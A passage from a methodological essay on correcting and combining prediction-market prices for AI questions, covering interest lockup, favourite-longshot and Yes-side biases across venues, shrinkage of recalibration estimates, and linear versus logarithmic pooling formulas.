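An analyst might therefore treat such a contract as a control for an AI contract with the same deadline. If c is the price of Yes on the near-impossible event and people are still buying No at 1 − c, the marginal buyer accepts 1 − c today for a dollar at the deadline. That makes d equal to 1 − c, and an AI contract at price q then fits beliefs from

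(q − c)/(1 − c) to q/(1 − c).

If the control trades at 4 cents, an AI contract at 10 cents is consistent with a probability between 6.3% and 10.4%. Subtracting the control's price from the AI contract's gives 6%, which is slightly below that range and so a poor best estimate. We can use the control's price to measure the discount, but not to tell where in the range traders' belief lies.

Even that measurement is shaky for the 2025 contract. A No share bought at 96 cents returns 4.2% a year with a year left, 5.6% with nine months left and 8.5% with six. A steady price therefore implies a rising required return. At a stable rate of 4.2%, No would have risen to about 98 cents by midyear. People may also buy Yes as a joke or hoping to resell it at a higher price. Gebele and Matthes themselves treat the contract as a stress case for demand unrelated to information.

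If nobody is buying No at the quoted price, the control is even weaker, because it shows only that potential buyers want a return of at least that much. This also affects the near-certainty frontier, which uses midpoints between quotes rather than completed trades.

Contracts on duller events make better controls. Gebele and Matthes list one on US inflation reaching 8.1% or more in 2025, far above the actual rate, and another on a US debt default by 2027. Credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, give an outside estimate of the remaining default risk. An analyst could collect several such contracts with roughly the same deadline and use the lowest Yes price, since novelty betting tends to push prices up. The controls must come from the same venue as the AI contract and have the same interest and conversion rules.

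### What simulated traders did with a two-year wait

Historical prices cannot fully separate the cost of waiting from the greater uncertainty of distant events. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) separated them by simulating markets in which the true probability was known. Each market had ten traders run by the language model GPT-5.2, each with $10,000. Half were prompted to have a high tolerance for risk and half a medium one.

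The event had a true probability of either 5% or 95%. Each trader saw 200 random draws made with that probability, which gave a good but imperfect estimate of it. After ten rounds of trading, traders could invest their remaining cash in a safe asset or a risky one. Maresca varied whether the event resolved in four days or two years and whether contracts earned interest, and ran 100 markets for each of the four combinations. Over two years, the safe asset returned 8% and the risky one 20% on average. Interest on contracts matched the safe return.

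Without interest, the final price missed the true probability by an average of 2.0 points in the four-day markets and 2.8 points in the two-year markets, a difference of 0.72 points before rounding. Interest cut that difference by about 83%, to 0.12 points. An extended version of Antweiler's model had predicted a bias of about 6 points, with a true probability of 5% leading to a price of 11.5 cents.

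The no-trade range helps explain how the prediction could be so far off. If everyone believes the probability is 5%, then with two years to go and interest at 4% a year, no one has a reason to trade at any price from 4.6 to 12.2 cents. The predicted price is near the top of that range, but the market can settle anywhere within it, and the simulated traders mostly kept the price closer to the true probability.

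Lockup had a much larger effect on participation. By the end of trading, contracts made up 74.9% of traders' wealth in the four-day markets, but only 16.9% in the two-year markets without interest. With interest, the two-year figure rose to 61.6%. The gap between prices and traders' stated beliefs also widened in the two-year markets without interest, so traders were not correcting errors they could see.

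The 0.72 points are an increase in average absolute error, so they do not directly measure a move toward 50%. They were calculated from last trade prices. With bid-ask midpoints, which are the better default for most AI contracts, the increase was 0.40 points and not statistically significant.

Maresca concludes that earlier work may have overstated the effect on prices. The simulation cannot establish whether this is true of real venues, because its traders never had to leave savings untouched for two years or worry that an exchange might fail, and no news arrived during the wait. Maresca also excluded cautious traders after they rarely bought contracts in pilot runs. A language model told to maximize its final wealth may lack the taste for gambling that Page and Clemen suspect in Intrade's customers. The simulation is stronger evidence that interest draws money into a market than it is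 for any particular correction in points.

### What the venues pay

When a venue pays interest on positions, r in the formula is roughly the return available elsewhere minus the venue's rate. In October 2024, Kalshi started paying 4.05% on cash and open positions, including positions on AI contracts. Maresca gives a rate of 3.25% for early 2026, while Kalshi's undated help page lists 3.50%, subject to a minimum balance. The rate can change at any time, so an analyst in late 2026 should look it up on the day of the calculation.

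Polymarket lists a 4.00% yearly reward, also variable, for thirteen events, all concerning elections, political leaders or a ceasefire in Ukraine. The list is undated and still includes three events on the November 2026 midterms, so it may be out of date. Unless Polymarket has since added an AI contract, money locked up in its AI markets earns no reward.

For someone who could earn 4% elsewhere, Kalshi's 3.50% interest leaves a net r of about 0.5%. A four-year contract at 40 cents then fits beliefs from 38.8% to 40.8% on Kalshi, compared with 29.8% to 46.8% on Polymarket. If Kalshi priced the contract at 36 cents and Polymarket at 40, a shared belief of 36% would fit both prices, so the 4-cent gap would not be evidence of disagreement. The Kalshi price would also be much more informative, because it fits a narrower range of beliefs.

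Interest does not solve the problem for traders who expect to earn more elsewhere. Someone who expects 10% a year from shares still gives up about 6.5% a year on Kalshi, and for that person the 40-cent price is consistent with any probability from 23% to 51%. On AI questions, this could affect Yes buyers more than No buyers, because the people most confident of rapid progress may also expect the highest returns from AI companies' shares.

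Subtracting the interest rate is an approximation, because both venues pay interest on the current value of a position. As Maresca points out, a trader who buys at 50 cents and sees the price fall to 25 then earns interest on 25 cents.

Lower collateral requirements could shrink r further. According to Tupikova (2026), in *Kalshi Asks the CFTC to Let Institutions Trade Event Contracts on Margin*, Kalshi's clearing house, which holds traders' collateral, was seeking approval for a few large traders to post less than the full amount. A trader who posts a quarter of the stake gives up the return on only that quarter. Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi to allow trading on borrowed funds*, reported in September that only some of Kalshi's contracts would qualify. In November, Srinivasan (2026), in *Kalshi Klear to accept US Treasuries as initial margin*, reported that the clearing house would accept government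 debt as collateral, in preparation for futures on single stocks. Traders can keep earning interest on such collateral, but these changes would lower r for an AI contract only if they applied to that contract.

### Play money and scored forecasts

Manifold users cannot put mana in a savings account, so a dollar interest rate is the wrong r for Manifold prices. But they do give up the chance to use that mana on other questions. Page and Clemen's example of a trader who makes 2% per trade applies here too, and an active, skilled user who holds a position for ten years could give up a return well above any bank rate. That return can't be looked up, but a near-impossible Manifold question with the same deadline would give a rough estimate, with the same weaknesses as the Polymarket control. Without such a question, it is better to leave the Manifold price uncorrected and treat it as uncertain.

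Metaculus forecasts need no correction for lockup because forecasters stake no money. Forecasters may care less about a score that arrives in ten years, but the delay reduces its value by the same factor whatever probability they enter, so an honest forecast is still their best choice if the scoring rule rewards honesty. Delay can make people less willing to revisit a question, which makes forecasts stale but doesn't pull them toward 50%.

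Whether a contract pays interest matters most for distant AI questions. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, a 50-cent real-money contract that pays no interest and resolves in ten years is consistent with any belief from 26% to 74%. If Metaculus forecasters put the same event at 35%, their forecast is compatible with the market price and provides most of the usable information.

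## Correcting the known bias of each venue

The interest traders forgo while their money is tied up explains only part of the bias in market prices. Over the last ten days of a Kalshi contract, a trader forgoes about 0.1% at an annual interest rate of 4%, yet cheap contracts still win less often than their prices imply. An analyst can estimate this bias by comparing earlier prices with outcomes, then adjust new prices for it. These estimates are hard to apply to AI questions because they come mostly from politics, sports, crypto and weather, and they differ in size and sometimes in direction.

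### Logistic recalibration

The usual method is logistic recalibration, which takes many resolved contracts and fits the equation

log-odds of Yes = a + b × log-odds of the price.

Calibrated prices give a = 0 and b = 1. A slope b above 1 means prices stayed too close to 50%, so the correction moves a 70% price up and a 30% price down. A slope below 1 means prices were too extreme. The intercept a moves every price in the same direction, and a negative intercept means Yes happened less often than prices implied.

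Suppose the slope is 1.83 and the intercept is zero. A 70-cent contract has log-odds of 0.847, and multiplying by 1.83 gives 1.551, or about 83%. A 30-cent contract goes to about 17%, so correcting the Yes price or the No price gives the same answer.

The 1.83 figure comes from Le's *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* and applies to political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a month from resolution. Le's data covered 353 million trades in 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts through 2025. Le excluded prices below 5 and above 95 cents and fitted a separate slope for each subject and time to resolution.

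| Venue and subject | 12–24 hours | 2 days–1 week | 1 week–1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Kalshi, sports | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Kalshi, crypto | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Kalshi, finance | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Kalshi, weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Kalshi, entertainment | 0.89 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| Polymarket, politics | 1.39 | 2.08 | 1.67 | 1.08 |
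| Polymarket, sports | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 1.34 |
| Polymarket, crypto | 1.11 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 1.07 |

Political prices are too close to 50% on both venues, but the size of the bias differs when a contract has more than a month to run, as many AI questions do. At that range, a 70-cent political contract corresponds to a probability of 81% on Kalshi and 71% on Polymarket. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis on 188,509 Polymarket markets, estimates an overall slope of 1.112, which would turn 70% into 72%. The thesis also finds that the bias grows with time to resolution, but Le's political slopes for Polymarket do not show this pattern.

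These slopes are less precise than they look, because thousands of trades can depend on a single election result. When Le allowed for that, the standard errors grew about fiftyfold, and roughly half of the variation between slopes turned out to be noise. Correcting with the slope alone also ignores the intercept. Political intercepts on Kalshi average almost zero, but a typical one is about 0.2 above or below zero, enough to put the corrected probability for the 70-cent contract anywhere from 79% to 85%.

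A market's bias can change within minutes. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) analysed 23 million Kalshi trades on basketball, baseball and ice hockey games. Prices were well calibrated for most of a game, but in the last ten minutes the calibration slopes ranged from 1.6 to 4.6. A slope therefore applies only to contracts at the same stage of their life as those used to estimate it.

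### The favourite-longshot bias

Bettors have long overpaid for unlikely outcomes (longshots) and underpaid for likely ones (favourites). The Intrade prices that Page and Clemen studied have this favourite-longshot bias, which corresponds to a slope above 1.

Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, measured the bias on 46,282 Kalshi contracts up to April 2025, using up to one price a day over each contract's last ten days. Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, while buyers of contracts above 50 cents made a small profit. The errors are much smaller in percentage points, because losing a cent or two on a 3-cent contract is a large percentage loss but reflects only a small error in the probability. The paper's fitted line puts the chance of Yes at 8.6% for a 10-cent contract and 70.6% for a 70-cent one.

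Bürgi and colleagues' results for politics conflict with Le's. In their political contracts, the tendency for expensive contracts to do better than cheap ones was small and not statistically significant. Their fitted line gives a 70-cent contract a 69.6% probability, while Le's slope gives it 83%. The two studies also rank subjects differently. Bürgi and colleagues found the tendency strongest in crypto, where Le finds slopes close to 1 for contracts near resolution.

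Weighting probably explains part of the difference. Le's slopes give more weight to larger trades, so a few heavily traded elections can dominate them, whereas Bürgi and colleagues count each contract at most once a day. The samples also differ in dates and prices. About two-thirds of the prices in *Makers and Takers* are either at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents, and Le excludes the most extreme of these. Interpreting a single ordinary contract is closer to the situation in *Makers and Takers*, so 83% is better treated as an upper limit than as a default. The bias on Kalshi also looked weaker in early 2025 than in 2024, so corrections based on older estimates may be too large.

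On Polymarket, the estimated favorite–longshot bias depends on how purchases are weighted. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) analyzed 588 million trades from November 2022 to March 2026. Purchases below 10 cents lost an average of 6.3% with every contract weighted equally and 19.3% with every dollar weighted equally, though the second estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a small gain. When the researchers grouped related contracts, such as all the candidates in one election, and weighted each group equally, the same purchases gained 4.1%. Purchases at 90 cents or more earned between 0.3% and 0.8% under all three weightings.

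Groups with many contracts lowered the average for longshots, though losses did not rise steadily with the number of contracts. The average may therefore be a poor guide to a stand-alone question, such as whether a lab will release a model by June. It is more useful for a market that lists a dozen companies as possible makers of the best model.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also report results for technology, the closest category to AI in any of these studies. Across about 3,600 resolved contracts, weighted equally, longshots lost 20.7% and favourites earned 0.8%. Weighting by dollars gives similar figures, but the longshot loss is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. A 20.7% loss on a 5-cent contract corresponds to a true chance of about 4%, and a 0.8% gain on a 95-cent contract to about 95.8%. A slope of 1.06 to 1.08 would produce both results. The conversion is rough, because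 average returns exaggerate errors on the cheapest contracts, but it suggests a much milder correction than Kalshi's political slopes do.

Option prices can be used to check a market for bias without relying on outcomes. *Do Prediction Markets Match Option Prices?* (2026) compares three Polymarket contracts on whether Bitcoin would pass a given price with the probabilities implied by Bitcoin options. Polymarket's probabilities were 6.3 percentage points higher on average. The gap was largest where the options implied a low probability, and increased with time to expiry. This is consistent with traders favoring longshots, but three contracts on one asset are too few to set the size of a correction.

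### A shift instead of a slope

Yang (2026), in *Are Prediction Market Prices Probabilities?*, proposes a different correction, adapted from the pricing of catastrophe bonds. It uses the normal-quantile scale, which replaces a probability with the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. For 50% the point is 0, and for 10% it is −1.28. Yang's equation is

Φ⁻¹(price) = Φ⁻¹(probability) + λ,

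where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to this scale and λ is the bias. To correct a price, the analyst subtracts λ and converts back.

Yang estimates λ at 0.183 for all real-money contracts together. A 10% price is −1.28 on the probit scale, and subtracting 0.18 gives −1.46, or about 7%. Yang's web page gives 8.4% instead, which would require a λ of about 0.10. That figure is probably an error, because another example on the same page, in which an event with a 10% chance trades at about 13.5%, matches the formula.

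Yang also estimates λ for each of six venues, using 290,730 resolved contracts and questions. The last two columns below show the result of applying each estimate to prices of 10% and 70%.

| Venue | Stake | Sample | λ | 10% becomes | 70% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Real money | 14,723 | 0.164 | 7.4% | 64.1% |
| Kalshi | Real money | 271,699 | 0.187 | 7.1% | 63.2% |
| Metaculus | Reputation | 1,845 | 0.287 | 5.8% | 59.4% |
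| Good Judgment | Reputation | 692 | 0.570 | 3.2% | 48.2% |
| INFER | Reputation | 90 | 0.635 | 2.8% | 45.6% |
| Manifold | Play money | 1,681 | −0.218 | 14.4% | 77.1% |

Yang's correction and Le's both lower a 10% price, but Yang's pooled λ lowers a 70% price to about 63%, while Le's political slope raises it to about 83%. Two analysts who each applied only one of these corrections could therefore end up 20 points apart.

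A slope correction pivots around 50%, while correcting for a positive λ lowers every price. *Comment on Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (Yang, 2026), a letter to Kalshi's US regulator, says that a positive λ makes markets understate the probability of likely events. The formula implies that markets overstate it, because a positive λ makes both longshots and favourites overpriced, with longshots more overpriced in proportion to their price.

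The shift also depends on which outcome the venue labels Yes. With λ = 0.183, the correction lowers a 70% Yes price to 63%. If the venue had worded the question the other way round, the Yes price would be 30%, and the correction would lower it to 24%, leaving 76% for the original event. So λ makes sense only as a measure of how much traders overpay for Yes.

There is separate evidence that Yes buyers overpay for some kinds of contract. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, compared Kalshi contracts about a single company or person with contracts on broad quantities such as inflation, share indices and crypto prices. Single-name contracts traded 4.5 points above the rate at which they resolved Yes, and Yes was too expensive at every price level. Those priced in the forties resolved Yes only 37% of the time. The average gap on the broad contracts was 0.2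 points.

These estimates can be compared as intercepts in the logistic equation. Near 50%, Yang's 0.183 is equivalent to about −0.29, and the single-name contracts priced in the forties imply about −0.36. Le's average intercepts are closer to zero, at −0.01 for politics and between −0.10 and −0.16 for finance, weather and entertainment.

Yang's figure may be larger because the model has only one parameter. If most contracts in the sample are cheap, a favourite-longshot bias will look like a general overpricing of Yes, even if expensive contracts are underpriced. Logistic recalibration has an intercept and a slope, so it can separate the two biases. It is the better choice for anyone with enough data to fit both parameters.

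### Whether the bias is a payment for risk

Yang interprets λ as a risk premium. Traders can't hedge a bet on an election by trading the election itself, so they may demand compensation for the risk. The main evidence is that λ is positive on the real-money exchanges and negative on Manifold, which uses play money. In the letter to the regulator, Yang argues that a purely psychological bias should appear whether or not money is at stake.

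The other half of the table is hard to reconcile with this. Metaculus, Good Judgment and INFER all have a higher λ than either exchange, although their forecasters risk no money and so need no compensation for risk. Something else must cause the bias on those sites, and it may well affect Kalshi and Polymarket too. For example, forecasters might overestimate the chance of change, or be slow to lower their probabilities when a deadline approaches and nothing has happened.

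An explanation based on a risk premium would also have to account for why the No side earns it, since both sides can lose their stake. That is plausible for a financial crash, where people might pay extra for a Yes share as insurance because it pays out when money is scarce, but much less plausible for a basketball game. As Yang acknowledges, Manifold differs from the exchanges in its users, topics and trading mechanism as well as its currency, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of money.

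Yang's estimates do not support using a risk premium as a reason to correct Kalshi and Polymarket but not Metaculus.

### Why the estimates transfer poorly to AI questions

Yang's estimate of λ for each venue comes from that venue's own questions. Kalshi lists thousands of contracts on tomorrow's temperature and tonight's games, and Metaculus does not, so a difference in λ may reflect the questions rather than the people answering them. If Kalshi, Good Judgment and Manifold all put an AI event at 30%, applying Yang's estimates would change those matching forecasts to 24%, 14% and 38%. Unless someone has compared the venues on matched questions, it is safer to apply the same correction to all of them, or none.

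None of these fits has a category for AI. On Polymarket, Le puts 42.5% of markets under "Other", which includes technology launches, and reports no slope for it. Borrowing a slope from another subject is risky, because Le predicted a subject's slopes poorly when using only the other subjects. Even within politics on Kalshi, slopes range from 1.53 to 2.87 for Electoral College contracts and from 0.54 to 1.64 for contracts on the Trump administration. An analyst who labels a contract on AI regulation "politics" still does not know which of these two groups it resembles.

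The single-name contracts that Bartlett and O'Hara study are closer in form to a contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI, and 41 of them concern OpenAI's governance. But most of the 15,516 contracts are about song and film rankings or the words someone will use in a speech or earnings call. A habit of betting that a politician will say a particular word may have little to do with how people price a technical milestone.

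The remaining risk is counting lockup twice, since a slope fitted to contracts far from resolution already includes its effect. For a 15-cent contract that pays no interest and has four years to run, the lockup adjustment from the previous section, at 4% a year, gives a midpoint of 9.1%. Le's Kalshi slopes for contracts more than a month from resolution average 1.32, which gives 9.2% on its own. Applying both corrections gives 4.5%, about half of what either gives alone.

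It is unclear how much of a long-horizon slope comes from lockup. Lockup accounts for much of the underpricing that Gebele and Matthes found in distant, near-certain contracts. But if it were the main cause of Le's slopes, they should be steeper on Polymarket, which pays no interest on most contracts, than on Kalshi. Beyond one month, they are steeper on Kalshi in all three subjects that Le compares, although part of the Kalshi data predates its interest payments. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe also find that longshot bets lose at least as much in markets where traders can share collateral between outcomes and so tie up less money.

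Nobody can subtract the overlap reliably, so an analyst should choose one correction for the long wait. If a contract is a few months from resolution and its subject has its own fitted slope, that slope is enough. For a contract that runs for years, the lockup range is the better choice, because most of the data behind the slopes comes from shorter contracts. The analyst can then add a slope fitted to contracts within about a week of resolution, since that slope includes almost no lockup effect.

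### Shrinking a correction when data are few

An estimate from few or poorly matched contracts should move the price only part of the way. If the fitted values are a and b, the analyst can use

a′ = w × a and b′ = 1 + w × (b − 1),

where w is a weight between 0, meaning no correction, and 1, meaning the full correction. A standard choice is

w = τ² / (τ² + s² + δ²).

Here τ is the typical size of a real bias, s is the standard error of the estimate, and δ is the typical difference between the bias on AI questions and the bias on the questions used to make the estimate. The weight falls when there are few data, because s is larger, or when the data come from questions unlike the AI ones, because δ is larger.

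For slopes, a τ of about 0.2 is consistent with the spread of Le's slopes after noise is removed. The standard error depends on the number of separate events, not the number of trades. For contracts priced around 20 or 80 cents, s² is roughly 3.3 divided by the number of events. If an analyst fitted a slope to only the 41 contracts on OpenAI's governance, s² would be about 0.08 and w about one-third, even with δ at zero. Several of those contracts probably depend on the same events, so the right weight would be lower.

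More data cannot make up for a poor match. If δ is as large as τ, the weight never exceeds one-half, however many contracts went into the fit. At that weight, the political slope of 1.83 becomes 1.42, and the corrected probability for a 70-cent contract is 77% instead of 83%. No one has measured δ for AI, but the poor predictions for left-out subjects suggest it is large.

The Kalshi contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030, priced at 44% in spring 2026, is an example with an intercept. The slope of 1.08 for technology contracts on Polymarket would barely change the price, giving 43.5%, but the single-name intercept of −0.36 would lower it to 35%. The intercept was estimated from 6,386 contracts, so s is small, but few of them resemble this one. Applying half the intercept gives about 40%, and the analyst should keep 35% and 44% beside it as the results with full correction and with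 none.

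## Choosing the formula that combines the numbers

Even after an analyst matches the contracts and corrects the prices, the venues' numbers will usually differ, so the combined probability depends on the formula. If two venues price an event at 30% and 80%, the common formulas give 55% to 63%. If they price it at 1% and 10%, the same formulas give 0.1% to 5.5%. The choice matters most for cheap contracts, which are common in AI markets.

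### The formulas

The linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities, with weights that add up to 1:

p = w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ.

The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds instead. Writing L(p) for the log-odds of p, it is the p that satisfies

L(p) = w₁L(p₁) + … + wₙL(pₙ).

Averaging the log odds with equal weights is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. For example, probabilities of 30% and 80% correspond to odds of 0.43 and 4. The geometric mean of those odds is 1.31, which corresponds to a probability of 56.7%.

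Multiplying the two odds without taking the square root gives odds of 1.71, or a probability of 63.2%. This formula treats each number as separate evidence, so agreement pushes the result further from 50%, and two venues at 80% combine to 94%.

Extremizing multiplies the pooled log-odds by a factor γ greater than 1. For two equally weighted venues, a factor of 1 leaves the logarithmic pool unchanged, and a factor of 2 is the same as multiplying the two venues' odds together. Recalibration with a slope above 1 uses the same arithmetic, but it corrects one venue's past errors, whereas extremizing allows for traders on different venues having different evidence.

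The median is the middle number. With two venues it equals the average of their prices, so it is a separate option only with three or more.

| Two venues' numbers | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 45.0% | 44.9% | 40.0% |
| 30% and 80% | 55.0% | 56.7% | 63.2% |
| 11% and 15% | 13.0% | 12.9% | 2.1% |
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| 90% and 99% | 94.5% | 96.8% | 99.9% |

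The linear and logarithmic pools nearly agree unless the prices are both far apart and close to 0% or 100%. Multiplying the odds gives a result much further from either pool, even for prices of 11% and 15%, so it needs a stronger justification.

The choice between these three formulas does not affect whether an event comes out as more likely than not, because all three exceed 50% exactly when the two numbers add up to more than 100%. The choice can change a decision that depends on a lower threshold. For example, someone who would act on a 5% risk would act on the linear pool of 1% and 10%, but not on the logarithmic pool.

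### When each formula is correct

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out when each formula gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. Suppose a client asks whether OpenAI will "announce AGI" by some date, without saying what counts. The price implies a 30% chance on a venue that counts only formal announcements, and 80% on one that also counts interviews with executives. If the client is equally likely to mean either, the answer is the average, 55%. The same reasoning applies if an analyst thinks one of two venues is well informed but can't tell which.

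Multiplying the odds is correct when two calibrated sources start from the same prior, the probability before any evidence, and then see independent evidence. Each source's odds already include the prior odds, so multiplying them counts the prior twice. For a prior π, the corrected formula is

combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π.

With a prior of 50%, the last factor is 1, and venues at 1% and 10% combine to the 0.1% shown in the table. With a prior of 5%, they combine to 2.1%. An analyst therefore has to choose a prior to multiply odds, and there is no agreed prior for a question such as when AGI will arrive.

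The evidence must also be independent. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of two medical tests, where a false positive on one makes a false positive on the other more likely. A patient who treats two positive results as independent will overestimate the chance of having the disease. Treating prices from two venues as independent creates the same problem when their traders have read the same announcement.

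Tammet and colleagues find that the logarithmic pool is correct when both sources repeat the same evidence. This is a good reason not to multiply the odds, but only a weak reason to prefer the logarithmic pool to the linear one, because calibrated sources with the same prior and evidence would report the same number, and either average would return it.

The logarithmic pool has an advantage over the linear pool when the sources' probabilities are too extreme. If two sources with independent evidence each report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies, averaging the log-odds exactly corrects the error. But most recalibration slopes measured on Kalshi and Polymarket are above 1, which means their prices tend to be too close to 50%.

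Tammet and colleagues also simulated how much using the wrong formula lowers the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The table shows the average loss per question, in bits, compared with reporting the correct probability.

| How the numbers arose | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two alternatives applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |
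| Independent evidence, 50% prior | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
| Both sources double their log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |

After ten questions, someone who bet in proportion to forecasts that lose 0.089 bits per question would have about 54% of the money they would have had by using the correct probabilities. The logarithmic pool has the smallest worst-case loss of the three, so it is a reasonable choice when the relation between the venues is unclear. The simulation is less informative about very cheap contracts, because in the independent-evidence case no source could report a probability below 5%.

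### How the forecast will be scored

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, tie the choice of formula to the rule that will score the combined forecast. Under the Brier score, the penalty for a forecast p is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. These differ by 2p − 1, which is linear in p. Under the logarithmic score, the forecast receives ln p or ln(1 − p), and these differ by the log-odds of p.

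Their method averages this difference across the sources and picks the forecast whose difference equals that average. This gives the linear pool for the Brier score and the logarithmic pool for the logarithmic score.

Whatever happens, the resulting forecast scores at least as well as the sources do on average, and no other forecast has a larger guaranteed gain over that average. For venues at 1% and 10%, the average Brier score is 0.895 if the event happens and 0.005 if it doesn't. A forecast of 5.5% scores 0.002 lower, which is better, in both cases. A forecast of 3.2% does slightly better than 5.5% if the event doesn't happen, but it is 0.041 worse than the average if it does.

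Under the logarithmic score, 3.2% gains 0.025 in natural-log units whether or not the event happens, while 5.5% gains only 0.001 if it doesn't. Neyman and Roughgarden describe the choice of score as a value judgment. Forecasts of 1% and 0.1% are almost the same under the Brier score but very different under the logarithmic score. The guarantee holds regardless of what the sources know, so it can't account for any overlap in their evidence.

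The formulas also respond differently to news. Suppose a model release multiplies the odds of an event by ten and both venues react fully. Prices of 1% and 10% rise to 9.2% and 52.6%, and their linear pool is 30.9%. If the analyst instead pools the old prices linearly to get 5.5% and then applies the news, the answer is 36.8%. The logarithmic pool gives 25.1% in either order.

When a market has more than two outcomes, the linear pool is more consistent than the logarithmic pool because its probability for one outcome doesn't depend on how the analyst groups the others. Suppose one venue gives companies A, B and C chances of 10%, 45% and 45% of having the best model, and another gives them 40%, 59% and 1%. The linear pool gives A 25% whether or not the analyst merges B and C into "another company". The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean of the venues' probabilities for each outcome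 and rescales the results to total 100%. It gives A 25.6% when the three companies are separate outcomes and 21.4% when the analyst merges B and C first.

### What a single merged market would show

Another way to choose a formula is to work out what the price would be if the traders from all the venues used one exchange with no fees. That price depends on how the traders decide how much to bet.

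Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, assume that traders maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth. This is known as Kelly betting, and it makes money grow fastest over a long series of bets. A trader with wealth w who buys x Yes shares at price m ends up with w + (1 − m)x if the event happens and w − mx if it doesn't. For a trader who believes the probability is p, the best purchase is

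x = w(p − m) / (m(1 − m)),

where a negative x means buying No. Purchases of Yes and No must balance, so the x values add up to zero. The factor m(1 − m) is the same for everyone and drops out, leaving Σw(p − m) = 0. The price is therefore the average belief weighted by wealth, which is a linear pool.

Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, assume exponential utility, −e^(−cy), where y is the trader's gain and c measures aversion to risk. Such a trader bets the same amount whether rich or poor. The best purchase is

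x = (L(p) − L(m)) / c.

Setting the total to zero makes the price the logarithmic pool of the traders' probabilities, which means its log-odds are an average of the traders' log-odds, each weighted by 1/c, the trader's tolerance for risk.

Both results extend from traders to venues. If each venue's price is the wealth-weighted average of its traders' beliefs, the merged price is the average of the venue prices, weighted by the total wealth of each venue's traders. With exponential utility, the weights are the traders' total risk tolerance at each venue. Neither calculation gives Metaculus a weight because its forecasters stake no money, so an analyst has to choose one on other grounds.

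The two models differ on cheap contracts because of how much sellers are willing to risk. Suppose traders on one venue believe the probability is 1%, traders on an equally wealthy venue believe it is 10%, and all of them are Kelly bettors. At the merged price of 5.5%, the sceptics who believe 1% have put 82% of their wealth into No shares, while those who believe 10% have spent under 5% of theirs on Yes. The sceptics can't push the price much lower because they are running out of money to bet. With exponential utility, wealth doesn't limit the traders' bets, and the price falls to 3.2%.

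The merged price therefore depends partly on traders' budgets and isn't automatically the best forecast. Both models also assume that traders' beliefs are fixed, although traders who met on one exchange would probably learn from each other. Kelly bettors who make only a fraction of the full bet behave as if they had partly adopted the market's view, and Beygelzimer and colleagues show that their weight in the price shrinks in the same proportion as their bets.

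The weights in a merged market would also improve over time. If two equally rich groups believe 30% and 80%, the price is 55%. If the event then happens, the first group's wealth is multiplied by 0.30/0.55 and the second's by 0.80/0.55, so their shares of the money become 27% and 73%. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is the same as using Bayes' rule to update the probability that each group is right.

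Separate venues lack this correction because a bad forecast on Manifold doesn't transfer money to anyone on Kalshi. Wealth on a venue may also have little to do with knowledge of AI. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) had to design special payouts to make each language model's best stake proportional to its expected advantage over the others.

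### Whether a price is an average belief

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, objects to reading a price as traders' average belief. He assumes that traders care only about their average gain, have fixed budgets unrelated to their beliefs, and take the price as given. Everyone whose belief is above the price π then spends their whole budget on Yes, and everyone below it spends theirs on No. A dollar buys 1/π Yes shares or 1/(1 − π) No shares. The two sides balance only if

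π = the share of traders whose belief is above π.

In October 2002, a contract on Saddam Hussein's removal by June 2003 traded at 75 cents. In Manski's model, 75% of traders must have put the chance above 75%, but the average belief could have been anywhere from 56% to 94%. For a price of π, the average belief lies between π² and 2π − π².

For a 10-cent AI contract, traders' average belief could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. It would be near 19% if a tenth of traders were almost certain of the event and everyone else was just below 10%. It would be near 1% if nine-tenths considered the event almost impossible and the rest were just above 10%. Manski says that prices near 0 or 1 are very informative about average beliefs. This is true in percentage points, but the top of this range is 19 times the bottom.

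In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) reply that Manski's result depends on traders who bet everything on the slightest advantage. They show that the price equals the average belief if traders have logarithmic utility and their wealth is unrelated to their beliefs. They also calculate prices for several other attitudes to risk. With beliefs spread evenly over 10 percentage points, the price is typically within a point of the average belief, although the error is larger for Manski's traders.

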